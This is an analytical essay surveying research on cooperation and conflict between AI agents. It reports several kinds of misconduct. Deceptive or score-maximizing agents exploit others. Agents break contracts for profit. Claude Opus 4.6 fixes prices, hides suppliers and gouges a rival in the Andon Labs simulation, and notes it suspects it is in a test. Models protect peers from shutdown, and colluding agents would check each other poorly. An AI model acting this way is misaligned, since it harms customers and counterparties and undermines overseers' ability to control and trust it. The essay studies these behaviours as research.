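Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, with 87.6% of its predictions correct. Because a model might recognize a famous strategy by its name, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the test with the class names masked, and again with nearly every name in the code replaced by a random string. o4-mini scored 88.0% on the first of these tests and 84.2% on the second, so it was mostly relying on the logic of the programs. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

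This accuracy might be enough for ordinary deals. Suppose the chess system cooperates whenever it judges that the theorem prover's program will cooperate, and 12% of those judgements are wrong. With the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used, its average payoff when it cooperates is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, compared with 1 from mutual defection. But the test was easier than a real encounter would be. Random guessing would have got half the answers right, and none of the 239 strategies was written to fool a reader, while a rival would have good reason to write code that only looked cooperative.

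### Agents that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play for them. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, Kimi K2. Each submitted a program that could read the other's, and the two programs played a ten-round game. The agents then looked at the scores and each other's code, and wrote new programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each experiment ten times, with ten rounds of writing per run. They told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

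The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player gains a point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two when the other player takes a coin of that colour, so cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. The score-maximizers and the deceivers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. The score-maximizers were strongest in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no type was best against every opponent.

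Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate evolving populations, in which more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the score-maximizers displaced both other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation may have survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like Tit for Tat are simple to program, whereas the Coin Game also requires reasoning about space and time.

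The programs analysed each other's code most in the first round. After that they relied more on the opponent's past actions, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler. By then the agents writing them could study the opponent's previous program, and a judging model classed only 9.9% of later programs as independent of it. But if a program no longer reads its opponent's current code, the opponent can exploit it by submitting a harmless program in one round and a treacherous one in the next.

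### Tournaments of programs and strategies

Ignoring the opponent's code also appeared to help in a 2013 tournament on LessWrong. People submitted 21 programs for a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which every program received its opponent's source code. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three top scorers ignored that code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time.

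Luck played a large part in this. Three entries were identical programs that always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28 points. When a reader ran the tournament another hundred times, all three averaged about 26, and the original winner fell to third. The new leader cooperated with programs that always cooperate. Against anyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, which could make an opponent simulating it run out of time. The runner-up simulated its opponents, but it had never cooperated in the original tournament. The reruns weaken the case for ignoring opponents' code, but they don't show that reading it led to cooperation.

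The next year's tournament used the repeated game. The organizer, who wrote as tetronian2, let programs run each other but not read each other's code. The most successful entries simulated their opponents and cooperated with those that would punish defection. Since the organizer changed both the game and the information available to the programs, we can't tell which change helped. Both tournaments also depended on how much time amateurs could spare for programming, so they are weak evidence about what capable AI systems would write.

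In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, one player receives 60 units and either splits them equally with the other or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English rather than code, and the decision can depend on the other player's document. Glass wrote nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out whether each would split or keep the units when paired with every strategy, including itself. When he gave the same 81 decisions to two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Opus 4.6 on 79 and Claude Fable 5 matched it on 78.

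A player's utility is the natural logarithm of one plus the units it receives, so sharing gives each player 3.43, while taking gives the taker 4.11 and the other player nothing. "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, won with 59.1 points. The strategy that always shared came second to last with 48.1, and the one that always took came last with 40.4.

Two of the best strategies nevertheless took from each other because they treat players who share with everybody differently. One punishes these players because their generosity sustains selfish players, while the other punishes anyone who would take from them. Both strategies share with Mirror and take from the strategy that always takes. Two AI systems could likewise agree to cooperate and still come into conflict over how to treat a weaker system.

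The cooperation in this tournament also depended partly on the interpreter, Claude. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is equally consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question for DupocBot. Claude settled on sharing because it reasoned that a document about reciprocity is cooperative in spirit, but a rival's interpreter might read the document differently.

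Two assumptions matter even more for self-improving systems. The first is that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, which Glass found is necessary for cooperation to be beneficial. If utility is proportional to units, the players get 60 in total whether they split the units or one takes everything, so sharing creates no surplus. Many of the goals that worry people, such as winning as many chess games as possible, may be close to this case. The second assumption is that every strategy plays both roles equally often, so a system that takes when it is strong does worse when it is weak. A system that expected always to be the stronger party would not have this reason to share.

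### Selfish players under different rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models choose their own moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other dilemmas. They tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, and told each to maximize its own points. They tried every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In games played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas.

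Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways. In one version, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. In another, partners changed every round, but players could see their partner's past moves and, in some runs, the moves of that partner's earlier partners. In a third, players could let a mediator move for them according to a published plan. In the last, players could agree on a contract that set payments between them based on their moves. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

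The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game, same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, own record visible | 0.32 | not tested |
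| Changing partners, fuller record visible | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, full cooperation and universal defection can both be equilibria under nearly all of these altered rules. Which one the models reached depended heavily on the rules. Reputation worked worst. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. If that persisted in more capable systems, cooperation among strangers would be hard to sustain.

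Selection eliminated the more cooperative models in single games and the less cooperative ones under the other rules. This supports the earlier doubt about Hendrycks's argument, since it suggests that competition among AI designs does not have to favour designs that treat each other badly. The result for repeated games is the most relevant to two systems with no authority over them, because repeated games require only the prospect of meeting again, while mediators and contracts need someone to enforce them.

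Other studies differ on how cooperative language models are. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length free-ride in public goods games, where players benefit from a common fund whether or not they contribute. But in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the models cooperated more than people did. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed, while a Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varies between developers and between generations of models from the same developer.

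High rates of cooperation are not always evidence of instrumental cooperation. A model that cooperates in every round, whoever its partner is, does not seem to cooperate for what it gets in return. The models in *CoopEval* fit the theory better. They defected when cooperation wasn't in their interest and often cooperated when it was, and their written reasoning mostly appealed to self-interest.

Some models also play repeated games well. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered language-model agents in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The agents did about as well as the best of these strategies and responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy.

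### Promises with and without enforcement

The game in *CoopEval* enforced contracts by making the payments automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could break their contracts. Agents acting as a customer and a catering supplier negotiated a contract in ordinary English, then carried it out over several weeks of payments and production while prices changed and some food spoiled or went missing.

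Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of episodes, depending on the model and conditions. They did it for the extra profit, even when the contracts were easy to fulfil. Telling the agents not to break contracts, or giving them incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1% but also significantly reduced their earnings.

A customer that pays first faces the commitment problem because it depends on the supplier's later choice, just as the theorem prover depends on what its rival does after the redesign. Poor contracts were an obstacle as well as dishonesty. In one very uncertain environment, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that would have benefited both sides if kept. Unless prompted, the agents also left out clauses about what to do if something went wrong, so even two honest agents could end up with a contract that one of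 them could not fulfil.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares enforced contracts with looser arrangements. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, and each also had two green chips for the neutral squares. A player scored 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards. On 20 boards neither player could finish alone, and on 40 only one could.

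In some games, players could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but they were free to break those promises. In others, they could first negotiate a contract that the game enforced. One kind of contract gave a player zero points if it could not supply a chip it had promised. Another let players promise a share of their final points in exchange for help.

The agents did poorly on the boards where only one player needed help, but contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did. This supports the view that binding promises matter most where one side has little reason to help the other. It doesn't show that contracts would protect a weak system from a strong one, because the stronger player could refuse to trade but could not take the other's chips.

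### Stronger players and abler players

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) varied how much power one agent had over a shared fund. Four copies of a model drew on the fund, which started at $120, for up to twelve rounds. In each round, an agent earned a third of what it withdrew plus a quarter of what all four left in the fund. The remainder then doubled, up to a maximum of $120, but the fund collapsed if less than $12 was left. In the basic game, the agents moved simultaneously and could each withdraw up to $30. In the "boss" game, one agent moved last and saw what the others had taken. In the "king" game, the last agent could also take everything that remained. In a final version, the king could lie to the others about how much the fund held.

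Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each game. Compared with the basic game, the share of runs in which the fund lasted all twelve rounds fell by 34.5% on average with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that could lie.

Many of the kings harmed themselves as well as the other agents. Suppose the other three agents withdraw $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes all $75 earns $25 and ends the game. A king that takes $15 earns $5 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, or $20, and the fund recovers to $120. Repeated over twelve rounds, this earns the king $240.

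GPT-4o and o3 came close to this in the runs where their funds lasted. As king, they took little at first and a large share only in the last round. Many other models failed although they seemed to understand the problem. When Borah asked six models to choose between an immediate maximum withdrawal and a sustainable plan, they chose the better-paying plan 92–96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was one of the six, but its funds always collapsed almost immediately when it played the king.

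A more capable selfish system would probably avoid the early collapses, because they are bad for the king too, but it would have no selfish reason to avoid the final grab. The rules also exclude the harshest option, which is getting rid of the weaker agents. A king would gain by doing this, because those agents contribute nothing to the fund's growth.

The king's power came from the rules, since all the agents were copies of one model. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) paired models of different ability. In one game, a player proposes how to divide a sum, the other is free to refuse, and the two can bargain over several turns. As proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro won an average of 83.35, far more than its opponent, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini. It also tended to do better in a game of trading resources.

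Models are less skilled at using a strong bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave model buyers and sellers better or worse alternatives to a deal and more or less time to negotiate. In bargaining theory, a side with a good alternative should hold out for more, but the models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices.

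In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their negotiating partners valued. The agents used this information in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Openness between AI systems may therefore do little for cooperation unless the systems can also use what they learn to make better proposals.

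In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information bargained over supply contracts and reached agreement 98.9% of the time. The agreements captured 95.4% of the possible gains before losses from delay. But the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, when ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. After losses from delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible gains, while ideal bargainers would have kept 96.4%. Private information, which can lead to war in Fearon's model, mostly led to wasted time here. Such delays would matter much more if one side were about to become stronger.

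These weaknesses may not last, because the 2025 bargaining studies tested models that are now well behind the best. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models created more value. Better bargaining would avoid some waste, but it would also help a strong system use its advantage over a weaker one.

### Copies, common interests and common enemies

Many of these experiments pair a model with itself, including all of those by Borah and Wyse and colleagues. Copies given the same role and information tend to reason alike, which could help them settle on the same terms. The chess system and the theorem prover might have been built by different developers and lack this advantage. *CoopEval* is more informative on this point because it mixed models from several companies, and it still found high cooperation under some rules.

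Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, a game with much less conflict. Two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but a hunter whose partner deserts would have done better to catch a hare. Neither gains by deserting a partner who stays. The choice about building successors, described earlier, can have the same structure. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium, in which both hunt the stag, so removing the temptation to cheat was not enough to guarantee cooperation.

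A shared rival can help AI agents cooperate. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three small models in a tournament that combined repeated games with competition between groups. For two of the three, Qwen3 and Phi-4, both elements were important for sustaining cooperation. If more capable systems behave the same way, they might cooperate most readily when they are competing against another group.

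*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes act to protect another model from shutdown without being asked. They might be imitating the loyalty found in human writing or playing out what looks like a familiar story, so the behavior is not good evidence that they ally for mutual advantage.

### From laboratory games to self-improving systems

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, including Axelrod's tournaments and the success of Tit for Tat, so they may cooperate in it partly because they recognize it. The models in *CoopEval* performed best in this game, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the reason is its simplicity or its frequency in training text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results are consistent with this, since cooperative agents stayed competitive in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the less familiar Coin Game.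 But the Coin Game is also more complicated, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also disguised the names in programs, which tests whether a model can follow a program's logic but doesn't prevent it from recognizing the game.

Prompts also supply the goals. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) gave each agent a line that read either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". *CoopEval* told its models to maximize points. This is useful for studying instrumental cooperation, because the experimenter knows which goal the agent was given. But the points have no use outside the game, and the model may keep habits from training that the prompt doesn't override. A model might break a catering contract for points but refuse to break a real one, or the reverse. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a model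 plays a selfish role than of what a system with selfish final goals would do.

The biggest gap in these experiments is that none of the agents improves itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents rewrote their programs, but the model that wrote them stayed the same. Winning a round did not make an agent smarter or give it more computing power for the next. The experiments therefore leave out the shifts in power that make bargains hardest to keep in Powell's model.

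Researchers could build those shifts into a simple game. The winner of each round could buy more computing time or switch to a stronger model, and either player could attack and end the game for a known penalty. If the trailing player attacked early when it saw its rival pulling ahead, but made peace when the rival could bind itself to share its later gains, the experiment would support the commitment explanation. If it attacked in both cases, or in neither, language models would be a poor guide to the rational systems in the theory.

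## What systems in use show so far

The stakes are higher for AI systems that set prices, trade or help build other AI systems than for agents in laboratory games, at least for the companies that run them. But the theory is about self-improving systems of comparable power, and today's systems only partly fit that description.

### How much AI does to improve AI

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

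The public part of the case depends mainly on an index of test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times. The 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

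METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But people still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

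AI still seems to lack judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, which is much harder to do for a decision about what to research next.

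Claude does much of the work on its successors, but it does so because Anthropic wants better models, not to reach goals of its own. For now, the self-improving system is a company together with its models, and people at the company decide what the improvement is for.

Those people already face some of the problems that the theory predicts for AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At the time, METR was measuring the acceleration of AI development at his own company. His call is consistent with that acceleration if he thinks that everyone would do better to slow down together but that a company would lose by slowing down alone.

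Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder for rivals to judge how quickly Anthropic is gaining on them. In Fearon's model, such uncertainty can prevent a deal.

The pace of AI progress may soon matter more. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

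### How close the leaders are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine sets of tests into its Intelligence Index. When a new version came out on October 27, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By November 18 it had also lost first place. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Google's newest model third with 61, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

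The lead changed hands at least twice in about three weeks, and only a few points separated the best models of three companies. This looks like comparable power, but there are several reasons to be careful about that conclusion.

The size of the gap between two systems depends on the tests. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) reports that Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points on the previous version of the index, but Argon was seven points behind on the new version. The index also doesn't measure how much harm one system could do to another, which is closer to what the theory means by power.

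Computing resources matter as well. Neon and Fable 5.2 score almost the same on coding tasks, but Neon costs an average of $6.86 per task and Fable $15.47. For the price of 1,000 tasks with Fable, a customer could run about 2,250 with Neon. A company with twice as many chips as its rival could run twice as many copies of an equally good model.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have more powerful unreleased models and use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. A company that looks three weeks behind might therefore be level with the leader or much further behind.

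Who gets access to a model can matter even when its abilities are known. Google first offered Carbon, which can find and repair software flaws by itself, to a small group of cybersecurity defenders. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a head start like this would shorten the time needed to prepare a defence, making it more likely that more than one system survives.

The same model also shows why a close race may not stay safe. Safety depends on how much the leader can do with its head start, and if progress doubles in speed, a three-week lead allows as much progress as a six-week lead did before. The leader's temporary advantage could therefore grow even if companies kept overtaking each other every few weeks.

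### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing algorithms have competed in real markets for much longer than language models have, and economists have measured the results. The best-known field study covers German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues used the stations' detailed price records. They did not know which stations had the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

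Adopting the software raised average margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) by about 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by about 28% when both adopted the software and did not change when only one did.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software was only better at predicting demand, because a station would then have gained by adopting it alone. It suggests that the programs competed less with each other than people had. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which could mean that the programs slowly learned not to undercut each other, or that managers adjusted them. Assad and colleagues could not see the programs or rule out that neighbouring stations bought them from the same supplier.

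Programs can also keep prices high without learning anything. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large online retailers of allergy medicines in the United States. Some could change prices hourly, and others only about once a week. If a fast retailer's program always slightly undercuts a slow rival, the rival knows that cutting its own price would win few customers, because the program would respond within the hour. The rival therefore keeps its price high, and the fast retailer can charge almost as much. Brown and MacKay estimated that this kind of competition raised average prices by about 5%.

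In this account, the fast retailer gains because its program commits it to a response that the rival can predict, much as a program does in a program game. Neither retailer has to promise anything or punish the other. Both do better than they would in an ordinary price war, and customers pay higher prices.

A common supplier can produce a similar result for a different reason. Many American landlords used rent-setting software from one company, RealPage, which drew on data from competing buildings. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found evidence of coordination among the software's users and estimated that this coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent on the apartments concerned. These landlords had all let the same company influence their prices. Two AI agents that run on the same company's model might coordinate in this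 way too, but that would not be evidence that independent systems would do so.

The petrol stations are therefore better evidence of instrumental cooperation than the landlords, although the data cannot show how the stations' programs came to cooperate. Both cases involve pricing, where each side can see the other's prices and react at once, and neither program could take over its rival's business.

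### Language-model agents in business

There are still few reports of language-model agents dealing with each other for real money. In late 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max made about 22%, while four of the six lost money. The models competed for rank, but the market was so large that one model's trades could hardly affect the others. The contest therefore measured how well the models traded but provides almost no evidence about whether they would ally with each other.

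In *Project Deal*, a trial in Anthropic's office (Anthropic, 2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and negotiated without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Employees whose agents ran on a stronger model got better terms than those whose agents ran on a weaker one, and the employees with weaker agents generally did not notice that their terms were worse.

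Both sides gain from a sale, so this was in a sense instrumental cooperation, but the gains went to the employees rather than the agents. The agents also had the same maker and could not take a bicycle without paying for it. The trial still shows that a difference in ability can change how the gains are divided without stopping trade, as the bargaining models predict.

The clearest report of agents allying against others' interests comes from a simulation in which the company Andon Labs has models run competing vending-machine businesses for a year and tells them to make as much money as they can. In a 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to fix prices at $2.50 for most items and $3.00 for water. It also kept its best suppliers secret and directed competitors to expensive ones. When a rival ran short of stock, Opus sold it chocolate bars at a markup of more than 70%.

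This is close to what the theory predicts for a system that treats others only as means. Opus cooperated on prices, where it earned more if everyone cooperated, and took advantage of its rivals where it could. But Andon Labs had given Opus its goal, and some of the model's notes suggested that it had detected it was in a game.

Agents with the same owner can cooperate even when the owner would prefer that they didn't. In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had one Claude agent run a small shop and another act as its chief executive to impose some financial discipline. The executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", and neither behavior made the shop money. The agents probably acted this way because they ran on similar models with a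 similar tendency to be agreeable.

Removing the benefit or the instruction would show whether either caused the cooperation. Replacing one of the agents with a model from another developer, while keeping the payoffs the same, would test the role of shared training. If the cooperation depends on shared training, it should weaken. Few reports from real businesses include comparisons like these.

### Helping at a cost to themselves

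In 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had helped one another toward a shared goal, sometimes in ways that hurt their own runs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a separate investigation, reported the same. Duclaux and colleagues describe this as puzzling for game theory, because helping seemed irrational for each agent individually.

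People who explain a sacrifice as self-interest usually point to what the helper gets back later. But an agent that gives up its own run may have no later chance to be repaid, like a player in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A good reputation would not benefit it either, unless it cared about what happened to later agents.

The agents may have cared about something beyond their own runs. If each wanted the group to succeed, giving up its run could serve that goal as well as finishing it. They would still be cooperating for the sake of a goal, but a shared one, and cooperation is harder between parties with different goals.

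Training could also have given the agents a habit of helping teammates, even when helping served no goal. Or the agents might have reasoned that near-copies of themselves would make the same choice, so they would all do better if each was willing to help. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give each agent its own score, or mix agents from several developers, and see whether the sacrifices continued.

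Agents should not all be counted as separate players, because a thousand agents running on one company's model might act as a single bloc toward a thousand running on another's. Alliances would then form easily within each bloc, but that would not make an alliance between the blocs more likely. Duclaux and colleagues also point out a danger for people, because some methods of overseeing AI depend on agents checking each other's work, and agents that helped each other too readily would check it poorly.

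### Systems that control their own improvement

A petrol station's pricing program does not become more capable when it earns more, because the station's owner keeps the money. Claude cannot decide to spend Anthropic's revenue on chips for its successor either. So nobody has yet observed a situation in which one AI system's gain today gives it the power to demand more tomorrow, which is the situation that makes war most likely in Powell's model.

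Today's systems also operate under authorities more powerful than they are. Companies can switch off their agents, and courts can punish companies for fixing prices. Two agents might keep an agreement only because of these controls. Commerce among AI agents could therefore grow a lot without showing what they would do if nobody could enforce the rules.

The hardest problem is that a weak system may cooperate only because it is weak. Like Bostrom's pi calculator, such a system behaves just as a trustworthy one would until it has a better option. A long record of peaceful trade between AI systems of similar strength would therefore be little help in predicting what one of them would do after a sudden breakthrough. There was a small hint of this problem in the vending-machine simulation, where Opus fixed prices with its rivals but overcharged one that was desperate for stock.
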